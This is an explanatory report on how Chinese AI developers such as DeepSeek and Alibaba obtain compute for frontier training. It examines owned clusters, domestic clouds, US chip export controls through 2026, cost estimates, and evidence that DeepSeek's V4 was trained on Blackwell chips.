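# Where Chinese Frontier AI Models Are Trained: Owned Clusters, Domestic Clouds, State Compute and Capacity Abroad

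## What does it mean to say that frontier training depends on Western clouds?

Frontier training means training a developer's most capable general-purpose AI model. It takes thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic these models require, working together for weeks or months. Many developers do not own that many chips, so they rent them from cloud companies, which run large data centres and sell computer time by the hour. The biggest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) are American. Much AI policy therefore assumes that anyone who wants to train a frontier model has to go through a Western cloud. If that is right, a government can monitor frontier training by requiring a handful of companies to check who their customers are, a duty known as customer verification or "know your customer" (KYC).

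China is the hard test of the premise that frontier training depends on Western clouds. Its leading developers, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, ByteDance and Tencent, train models that trail the strongest American ones by some months, despite US export controls meant to deny them the best chips. A common view is that they make up the shortfall by renting computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips. How much Chinese developers rely on such access is a factual question, but the premise combines several factual claims that have to be separated before anyone can check them.

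### What a training run needs

Most of the computing goes into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Shorter stages, together called post-training, then refine it. Engineers measure a run's size in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

A round figure for training a large recent model is 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H200 chip can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but no run reaches that peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If utilisation, the share of the peak achieved, is 40 per cent, the run uses about seven million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). That takes about 29 days with 10,000 H200s and nearly five months with 2,000.

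The chips also have to form a cluster, connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job, because each chip holds only part of the model and constantly needs results from the others. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. The eight chips in each server exchange data at 200 gigabytes a second in each direction, but each chip has only 50 gigabytes a second for data going to other servers. Because of this fourfold gap, the engineers designed the model so that each token (a word or part of one) goes to at most four servers.

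Power is the other physical limit. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's research note, lists the H200 at 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw seven megawatts before cooling. The block of machines also has to stay together. When one chip fails, the run typically stops until engineers restart it from the last saved copy. Inference, which means running a finished model for users, has far looser requirements because separate requests can go to machines in different cities.

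A developer can buy such a block. This is worth the money if the chips stay busy for years, and it lets the engineers design the network to suit the model, but the developer pays up front and is left with ageing chips. Renting spreads the cost over time and leaves the ageing chips with the cloud company, but that company must have a large enough block free. A start-up may also receive capacity as part of an investment. The cloud company takes shares and pays for them partly in cloud credits, which are prepaid rights to use its machines, so it also gains a customer.

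US law has given Chinese developers another reason to rent chips. Chris McGuire pointed out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that US controls let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips through the cloud but forbid them to own the same chips. A rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, has limited this access, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

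### Three claims inside one premise

"Frontier training depends on Western clouds" contains at least three claims:

1. The rental claim: developers train on capacity that they rent.
2. The landlord claim: the company that runs the machines for them is Western.
3. The chip claim: the chips are of Western design.

A hypothetical developer in Hangzhou, Lantern, could get the computing capacity to train a model in three ways. If it rented Ascend chips, which the Chinese company Huawei designs, from a Chinese cloud, only the rental claim would be true. If it bought the Ascends and paid a Dutch company to house and run them, it would own its computing capacity and the chips would be Chinese, but the operator would be Western. If it bought Nvidia chips and ran them in its own building outside Hangzhou, only the chip claim would be true.

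The Dutch offer is contrived, because in practice a Western landlord nearly always comes with a rental contract. But the other two arrangements are ordinary, and they matter since different policies depend on different claims. Customer verification by Western clouds requires both the rental claim and the landlord claim, because a cloud company can check only its own customers. Chip export controls require only the chip claim, which has the most obvious support. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) states that Chinese models train "overwhelmingly on American chips". This supports only the chip claim, as it leaves open who owns the chips and who runs them.

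Four questions therefore apply to every case below: who owns the machines, who operates them, where they are located, and who designed the chips. A cluster of Nvidia chips in Malaysia that a Malaysian company owns and runs for a Chinese developer is American only in its chip design.

None of the three claims is about location, but the law can depend on it in odd ways. Under the current US licensing rule, an H200 bound for a Chinese company's data centre in China can get a case-by-case review. If the same company wants the chip for a data centre in Malaysia, its application faces a presumption of denial. The question about design also needs care, because the company that designs a chip usually doesn't manufacture it. TSMC of Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, and McGuire writes that it also illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the bare silicon of the chip, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

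Chinese developers get computing capacity in four main ways, which they often combine. An owned cluster is made up of chips that belong to the developer training on them. A domestic cloud is a China-based company that rents out capacity, such as Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud or ByteDance's Volcano Engine. The state computing network consists of data centres that Chinese governments and state-owned companies plan, fund or run, together with the systems that link them. Offshore compute is capacity outside mainland China, whether the developer rents it or owns it through a subsidiary.

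### US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, decides which American chips Chinese buyers may have. On 31 August 2022 Nvidia told investors in a filing that the government had blocked exports of its A100 and H100 chips to China, according to a Gamers Nexus chronology of the controls. A general rule followed on 7 October and set its threshold at the A100, a chip from 2020. The analyst Gregory Allen explained in testimony to Congress that the rule measured chips by their processing power and the speed of the links between them.

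A chip had to exceed both limits to fall under the ban. Nvidia therefore kept its chips' computing speed but slowed the links between them, selling China the A800 in place of the A100 and the H800 in place of the H100. The H800's links run at 400 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, compared with 900 for the H100. Chinese companies could buy the H800 for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*.

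The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) closed the gap with a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule replaced link speed with "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) gives the thresholds as a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with enough processing performance per unit of area. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold.

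Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell far below that line but kept its fast memory. Nvidia sold it freely until April 2025, when Washington told the company it needed a licence (Caixin Global, 2025). In August BIS approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Within months, Chinese regulators barred imports of the H20.

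In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip. Free Malaysia Today's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) notes that the deal left out Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Under the new policy, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the Chinese recipient must run know-your-customer checks on anyone who uses them remotely. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers, which seems to shut out any chip that Nvidia makes only for China, since it would have no US shipments.

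Washington then cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but Beijing held back large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Kress gave no reason. McGuire had judged that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to win better chips, but this is less plausible now that Beijing has restricted the better chips too.

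The much wider AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put chip exports to most of the world under a tiered licensing system. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and removed most of it in November 2026.

| Nvidia chip | Peak at 16 bits (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory | Legal status for sale to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 40 or 80 GB | Off limits from August 2022; in principle open to case-by-case review since January 2026 |
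| H800 (Hopper) | about 989 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | Free sale until autumn 2023; licence needed since, with no evident route to one |
| H20 (Hopper) | about 148 | about 2,400 | 96 GB | Free sale until April 2025; licence needed since |
| H200 (Hopper) | about 989 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | Case-by-case review since January 2026; Nvidia no longer ships it |
| B30A (Blackwell, designed for China) | about 1,250 | about 30,000 | 144 GB | Presumption of denial |
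| B300 (Blackwell) | about 2,500 | about 60,000 | 288 GB | Presumption of denial |

The A100's figures come from Nvidia's data sheet, and those for the H20, H200 and Blackwell chips start from MUFG's figures. The H800 row assumes that the chip matches the H100, which has the same processor die as the H200, in 16-bit arithmetic. Blackwell's TPP reflects 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips cannot do, so dividing it by 16 would overstate Blackwell's 16-bit speed. Blackwell's 16-bit entries use the Institute for Progress finding that a B300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and assume that it runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8.

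The H20 does arithmetic at about 15 per cent of the H200's speed but has more than 80 per cent of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. Training is usually limited by arithmetic and inference by bandwidth, so the H20 is respectable for serving models but poor for training them. The run that took 10,000 H200s 29 days would take 10,000 H20s about six and a half months. The gap between Hopper and Blackwell is smaller than it looks, because a developer can buy more of the weaker chip. The Institute for Progress, which warned against the H200 sale, estimated that a Chinese laboratory could use H200s to match an American training cluster at about 50 per cent higher cost.

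### Where the evidence comes from

Chinese developers do not publish inventories of their machines, and the available sources vary widely in quality, so each figure below is given with its type of source. Technical reports, written by the engineers who ran the training, are the best evidence for the type and number of chips in a particular run, but they tend to leave out commercial matters such as who owns the building. On the speed of the H800's links, Zhao and colleagues give 400 gigabytes a second, while *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 300. Zhao and colleagues' figure is more credible because they had to design a model around those links.

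A company that sells shares to the public must file a prospectus, and false statements in it carry legal penalties. Prospectuses are a good source on suppliers and rental bills but seldom include chip counts. The annual accounts of listed groups such as Alibaba and Tencent report equipment spending, but they combine servers with much else.

Other evidence comes from anonymous sources. Allen's account of what Washington expected from the 2022 rule relies on unnamed government sources, and Reuters' figures for H200 deliveries rely on people familiar with the matter. Such people may know things that no filing contains, but they may also have an interest in what gets reported. A US official who tells a reporter that a Chinese company trained on smuggled chips may be arguing for tighter controls, and a Chinese executive who praises domestic chips may work for a company that sells them.

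## How does DeepSeek train on machines it owns?

DeepSeek got its first machines from High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund with the same founder, Liang Wenfeng. The fund first built Fire-Flyer 1, a cluster of about 1,100 GPUs that cost nearly 200 million yuan. In 2021 it built Fire-Flyer 2, with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and a budget of about 1 billion yuan (roughly $155 million). This was before the United States restricted the A100 in August 2022, so DeepSeek had a large cluster available when High-Flyer set it up in 2023. Which of the two companies owns the chips is unclear, but DeepSeek did not need a cloud company to supply them.

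### The design of Fire-Flyer 2

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which Liang co-wrote, describes the second cluster in detail. The cluster has about 1,250 servers with eight A100s each, and nearly 200 more servers for storage.

Nvidia's ready-made server for the same chip, the DGX-A100, has nine network cards and eight chips that exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second. High-Flyer's engineers chose a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into PCIe, the standard expansion slot in ordinary servers, and gave each server a single network card. This was enough in 2021, when popular models for recognising images or classifying text had under a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and so needed little memory and little traffic between chips.

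The engineers also economised on the network by splitting the cluster into two zones of about 600 servers, with fast connections inside each zone and only a few links between them. The scheduling software lets at most one job at a time run across both zones.

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | Equivalent cluster of DGX-A100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Measured 16-bit speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | 220 | 263 |
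| Power per server (watts) | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Price of servers (relative units) | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Price of network (relative units) | 350 | 4,000 |
| Total price (relative units) | 11,600 | 23,000 |

By these figures, Fire-Flyer 2 gets 84 per cent of the speed for half the price, or about 1.7 times as much computing for the same money. Two thirds of the saving comes from the servers and one third from the network. But the designers made this comparison themselves, and their speed test, matrix multiplication on a single chip, doesn't measure traffic between chips, which is the design's main weakness.

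High-Flyer's engineers dealt with that weakness in software. After each training step, the chips have to add up the corrections each has calculated for the model. Nvidia's standard library passes these corrections from chip to chip in a ring, which clogs the expansion slots. They wrote a replacement, HFReduce, that copies the corrections into each server's main memory, has the server's CPU add them up, and then sends the total over the network. In tests on 16 to 1,440 chips, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes a second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's library.

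To train large language models, High-Flyer's engineers later had to add bridges to Fire-Flyer 2 that join its chips in pairs at 600 gigabytes a second. When they trained a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, going from 40 chips to 640 cut the time per step from 79.6 seconds to 6.5, so training ran about twelve times faster on sixteen times as many chips. Fire-Flyer 2 could thus train early language models, with some loss of efficiency as runs grew.

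Even a 640-chip run uses only a small part of a 10,000-chip cluster, so the other chips need work too. The scheduling software is meant to keep 99 per cent of the chips busy by interrupting jobs, saving their state and resuming them later. An and colleagues estimate that renting from a cloud provider for about two years can cost as much as buying a whole cluster, so buying pays off only if the work lasts that long.

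They also list rack rental among the operating costs, so the chips may be in a building that someone else owns, even though DeepSeek's own staff run them. The whole cluster draws just over three megawatts, which many commercial data centres could supply.

### What the $5.576 million measures

DeepSeek trained V3, which it released in December 2024, on newer chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes "our cluster" of 2,048 Nvidia H800s and gives the GPU-hours for each stage. Pre-training took 2,664,000, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total is 2,788,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running all 2,048 chips for about 57 days. The report estimates the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

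DeepSeek's count of GPU-hours is plausible, though some commentators doubted that so few could produce such a strong model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip would have to average about 343 trillion operations a second to complete that in 2,664,000 GPU-hours. This is 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak, an ordinary level of utilisation, and DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different formula and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, some 10 per cent below DeepSeek's figure.

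V3's training looked extraordinarily efficient compared with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours on faster H100 chips and performed no better than V3. Most of the gap in GPU-hours, which was elevenfold, arose because Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3 uses.

So the GPU-hours are credible, but the dollar figure is easy to misread because DeepSeek did not pay anyone $2 an hour. An and colleagues' rule that two years of rent equals the purchase price gives a rough estimate of what the chips cost to buy. At $2 an hour, that is about $35,000 per chip, or $72 million for 2,048 chips. This is thirteen times the published figure, and DeepSeek or High-Flyer had to pay for the chips upfront.

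On the other hand, the run used only 57 days of the chips' life. If they last four years and are never idle, V3's share of the $72 million is about $2.8 million, or about $5.6 million if they are idle half the time. The $5.576 million is therefore a reasonable price for the chip time but a poor guide to what a company must spend before it can train such a model. DeepSeek's engineers say the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, because it counts only GPU-hours.

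V3 contradicts two of the three claims about frontier training. DeepSeek did not rent the chips, judging by its engineers' description, and no Western cloud company operated them. Only the claim about chips holds, because Nvidia designed the H800.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, is V3 with further training. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this further training took about 147,000 GPU-hours on 512 H800s, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent. Headlines that gave this as the cost of building R1 left out the $5.576 million for V3.

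According to the paper's supplement, DeepSeek used A100s to prepare the experiments on a smaller model. By then, it was evidently using the older cluster for research and the H800s for the final runs. Both published cost figures omit this kind of research spending.

### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

The number of chips used in a single training run is only the minimum a developer has, and estimates of DeepSeek's total stock are far higher than 2,048 H800s. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on television, without giving evidence, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of the banned H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the same month that DeepSeek had around 50,000 Hopper chips in total, of which only about 10,000 were H100s. The rest were about 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. SemiAnalysis also estimated total spending on servers at about $1.6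 billion.

The mix matters because H20s are much slower at arithmetic than H100s. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the whole stock has the arithmetic power of about 24,500 H100s, half of what Wang described. Four fifths of the chips would also be models that Nvidia could at some point legally sell to China. SemiAnalysis did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figures. The figures are compatible with the 2,048 chips used for V3, since a developer also needs chips for research and for serving users.

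*Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes a 2024 interview in which Liang said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His complaint of a shortage fits a developer with a modest stock of chips, but one with 50,000 would probably want more too.

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated the chips were H800s that DeepSeek had acquired lawfully.

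In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips that smugglers had taken out of data centres abroad. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such data centres and that the story seemed far-fetched. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Neither The Information nor the official published technical evidence.

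### What V4 reveals about its hardware

DeepSeek released its next model, V4, in April 2026 in two sizes. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before, V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and V4-Flash about 2.5 × 10^24. V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3. At the same speed, V3's cluster would have needed about 160 days to train it, so DeepSeek could have trained V4 on its old machines, though slowly.

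DeepSeek published much less about the machines it used for V4 than about those it used for V3. The V3 report has a section on compute clusters and a table of costs in its introduction, but the V4 report has neither. The V4 report's accounts of infrastructure and pre-training do not give the type or number of chips used for training, the GPU-hours or the cost.

According to the report, DeepSeek's engineers tested a method for overlapping calculation with data transfer on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, and measured a gain of 50 to 73 per cent on general inference. This shows that V4 can run on Ascend chips, but not that DeepSeek trained it on them. Digital Today, citing The Information, had also reported before the launch that V4 could run on Ascend chips.

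The way V4 uses its network faintly suggests that it was designed for much faster links than V3's cluster had, although better software may explain part of the change. DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit that slow links had forced on V3. It calculates that each gigabyte per second of link speed can keep up with about 6.1 trillion operations a second. An H800 can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so at that ratio it would need links of about 320 gigabytes a second. The links between servers in V3's cluster ran at 50 gigabytes a second.

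Will DePue published much stronger evidence in November 2026, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) identifies DePue as a former OpenAI employee. A model's parameters start as random numbers, laid out in a pattern that depends on how many processor cores the chip generating them has. Traces of these starting numbers survive training. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, DePue could recover the traces and search about six trillion combinations of starting seed and layout for one that reproduces them.

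V3 matches Nvidia's Hopper generation, as DeepSeek had disclosed. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. All four are Blackwell chips that require a US licence for export to China, and no one has reported such a licence. DePue expected chance alone to produce a match of at most about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The study matched six models from four Chinese developers to Blackwell chips, and the strongest evidence for each ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

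The evidence that DeepSeek trained on Blackwell chips is strongest for V4-Flash. DePue reproduced that model's pattern on a physical Blackwell chip and ruled out the one known alternative, a specially configured AMD chip. For V4-Pro, DePue considers the AMD explanation very unlikely. The pattern shows only which kind of chip DeepSeek used to create the starting numbers, and a developer could in principle create them on one machine and train on another. A developer would have little reason to do that for a run of this size, so DeepSeek probably trained both models on Blackwells.

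DePue also estimates that V4-Pro would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000 chips, and that V4-Flash would have needed 1,000 to 1,500. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, which includes the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. At DePue's price of roughly $70,000 per chip, V4-Pro's cluster would cost $140 million to $175 million.

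This evidence supports the US officials' claim about the type of chip, but not their claim about smuggling. DePue does not determine where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. If DeepSeek owned the Blackwells and kept them in China, someone must have evaded US export controls. If it rented them in a data centre abroad, it may have done nothing illegal, because US rules allowed such rentals until November 2026. The two V4 models match different kinds of Blackwell machine, which suggests at least two clusters, possibly with different owners.

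DeepSeek's reputation for not needing to rent computing power therefore rests on V3 and R1. For V4, its strongest model line, there is good evidence about who designed the chips, but almost none about who owned or operated them or where they were.

### The planned site in Inner Mongolia

Bloomberg reported in 2026, citing people familiar with the plan, that DeepSeek is developing a one-gigawatt data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. This is the company's largest known project, and DeepSeek would clearly own it. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* reports that the site is about 350 kilometres from Beijing and that part of it should open by the end of 2027. That is too late for training V4, so any Blackwells that DeepSeek had in Inner Mongolia in February 2026 must have been at another site.

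DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which draws on a September 2026 Bloomberg report. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which also draws on Bloomberg, contradicts this by stating that neither the size of the order nor the chip model is public. It gives late 2027 or early 2028 for the opening. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. Many outlets have repeated the 160,000 figure, but they all rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so they count as a single source.

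Huawei may struggle to fill DeepSeek's order. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) that shortages of advanced memory and other parts limit 2026 output of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands of chips. Huawei also has other customers to supply and wants to export a few chips, so the order could take more than a year to fill. The chip was not due until the last quarter of 2026, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). Huawei can link up to 8,192 of the chips into one machine, which it calls a supernode, so the order would fill about 20 supernodes.

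DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT with training in mind. This fits a CBINEWS report that DeepSeek says a shortage of high-end computing power limits how many requests V4-Pro can serve, and expects to cut the price sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes arrive in large numbers. Running inference on Ascend chips could still help with training indirectly, because it frees Nvidia capacity.

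The 160,000 chips would also need only part of the site's power. One gigawatt would provide more than six kilowatts per chip, about nine times the power rating of an Nvidia H200 and more than enough even with generous allowances for cooling and networking. Bloomberg's sources do not specify what DeepSeek would do with the rest.

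## How does Alibaba train Qwen on its own cloud?

Alibaba, an e-commerce company based in Hangzhou, develops Qwen and owns Alibaba Cloud. It was already running the cloud business when it began developing Qwen, whereas DeepSeek got its first machines from a hedge fund. Alibaba Cloud had 38.1 per cent of China's AI cloud market in 2025, more than any competitor, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026).

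The same announcement set out a new company structure. One division, AI Cloud and Compute Services, combines the cloud business with T-Head, Alibaba's chip design subsidiary. Another, AI Labs and Applications, has the labs that develop Qwen and the products that use it. When the labs train a model on Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba owns, operates and uses the machines. The rental claim and the landlord claim are therefore both wrong for Qwen, at least inside China. Alibaba also has capacity in Southeast Asia, where ownership can be more complicated.

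### What is public about the training runs

Alibaba Cloud sells its large AI clusters under the name Lingjun. In a 2024 conference paper, its engineers described a network that joins about 15,000 GPUs in one block for training large models. That is more than seven times as many GPUs as DeepSeek used for V3. The network uses two layers of switches instead of the three that conventional designs of that size need. Each server connects to two switches, so one broken switch does not stop a run.

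Alibaba also has scheduling software that manages clusters with several makes of chip, including its own. A single training run is only as fast as its slowest chip, so this software is probably more useful for assigning different jobs to different chips than for mixing chips within one run.

The Qwen3 Technical Report, from May 2025, gives the size of the model and its training data but has no table of GPU-hours like DeepSeek's. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, uses 22 billion of them for each token and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 50% more than DeepSeek-V3's.

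Estimates for newer models are rougher. Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba launched in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters, but Alibaba's results do not give how many it uses per token or how much text it was trained on. If it matched DeepSeek's V4-Pro in both the share of parameters used per token (about 3 per cent) and the amount of training text, training took about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about six weeks on 10,000 H200s at 40 per cent utilisation.

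Its successor, Qwen4-Max, also has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026). 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026) dates its release to September 2026, but Bloomberg reported a launch in mid-November. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but, according to Bloomberg, not those of Qwen4-Max. Outsiders could therefore look for traces of the training chips in Qwen3.8-Max, as Will DePue did with DeepSeek's V4, but not in Qwen4-Max.

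### The 380-billion-yuan plan

In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend more than 380 billion yuan (over $50 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure in the next three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. That September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company would spend more than it had announced.

The original plan averages about 32 billion yuan a quarter. Alibaba's capital spending averaged nearly twice that in the June and September quarters of 2026, at 67.7 billion and 50.5 billion yuan. In the same quarters of 2025 it was 38.7 billion and 31.5 billion. The 31.5 billion figure is from 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Spending in these four quarters totaled 188 billion yuan, about half of the plan.

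However, the figures cover the whole group, not just AI. Alibaba attributes part of the increase to higher component prices, the timing of purchases, and extra general-purpose processors (CPUs), which AI agents need. Its stock of AI chips has therefore probably grown more slowly than its spending.

A training cluster accounts for little of this money. At about $35,000 per chip, the price derived above for DeepSeek's H800s, a 10,000-chip cluster would cost $350 million, less than 5 per cent of Alibaba's capital spending in the September quarter. Most of the rest probably pays for capacity to serve cloud customers and run finished models. Whether Alibaba can train the next Qwen depends much more on which chips it can get than on its budget.

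Even so, the programme strains the group's finances. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter. In August 2026 Alibaba raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares and said it would spend all of it on AI, mainly infrastructure.

In September 2026 Alibaba still planned to have more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, twenty times the size of DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia. But on 19 November Wu told analysts that policies on computing capacity were changing around the world, and that Alibaba might cut both its long-term computing target and its total investment. 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) links the possible cut to US chip export rules announced three days earlier. Sean (2026) writes in *Alibaba Cloud* that the 20-gigawatt plan may shrink until Alibaba's own chips ship.

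Wu expects cloud revenue to grow 30 to 45 per cent next year, compared with 53 per cent in the September quarter. If American rules can slow Alibaba this much, it evidently still needs foreign chips, sites or both.

Accounts of the call differ on when spending peaks. 饶 reports that Wu expects the heaviest investment in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports Wu as saying that Alibaba is already moving past its period of heaviest investment.

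### T-Head's chips and the Guangdong centre

Alibaba plans to replace foreign chips with T-Head's Zhenwu series. The current model, the M890, came into full use in 2026, and Alibaba Cloud offers it in supernodes of 64 chips. The next chip, the V900, is due in the first quarter of 2027, with three times the M890's computing power, according to the Chinese newspaper Daily Economic News. The J900 should follow in 2028.

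Alibaba Cloud says its new network design can link up to 500,000 chips in one V900 cluster, according to 凤凰网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：正使用自研芯片训练下一款新模型* (2026). The figure is a design limit, and the V900 is not yet on sale.

A much smaller Zhenwu cluster already exists in Shaoguan, Guangdong province, where Alibaba and the state-owned operator China Telecom opened a centre with 10,000 Zhenwu chips in 2026. Alibaba plans to expand it to 100,000. Roy's *Alibaba launches 10,000-card AI cluster as China ramps up tech push* reports that the chips are for both training and inference and can work as a single system, with delays of about four microseconds. Alibaba claims about 30 per cent higher efficiency and nearly ten times the throughput per chip, but Roy gives no baseline for either figure. The article appeared on a cryptocurrency news site, so it is weak evidence for technical details.

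Alibaba probably does not train Qwen's largest models at the Guangdong centre. Roy writes that the centre can support models with hundreds of billions of parameters, whereas Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion. Small and medium-sized businesses can rent the centre's Alibaba-designed chips through China Telecom's platform, by the chip or by the hour. Roy does not specify which company owns the chips.

### Has Qwen trained on Alibaba's own chips?

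The main evidence is Wu's statement on the November call that Alibaba had begun training its next generation of models on this year's T-Head chips, according to 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：未来绝大部分模型会完全依赖于国产芯片做训练* (2026). The statement is probably true, because chief executives who mislead investors can face legal penalties. But it omits the size of the model, the number of chips and the stage of training, so it could refer to a full pre-training run or to something much smaller.

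Wu added that the new chip due in early 2027 would be fully able to support training very large models, which suggests that the M890 is not. His remarks also suggest that Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max were trained mainly on other companies' chips, since otherwise he could have pointed to a finished flagship instead of one still in training.

According to Yicai Global's account of the call, Wu contrasted the coming supply of domestic chips with Alibaba's earlier reliance mainly on chips from outside suppliers. Those suppliers probably included Nvidia, since the Institute for Progress found that Chinese models are trained overwhelmingly on American chips. That finding probably holds for Qwen's flagships so far, although Alibaba has not confirmed which chips it used.

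Wu, whose company sells domestic chips, also predicted that most models from Alibaba, its partners and its customers would eventually rely entirely on domestic chips for both pre-training and post-training.

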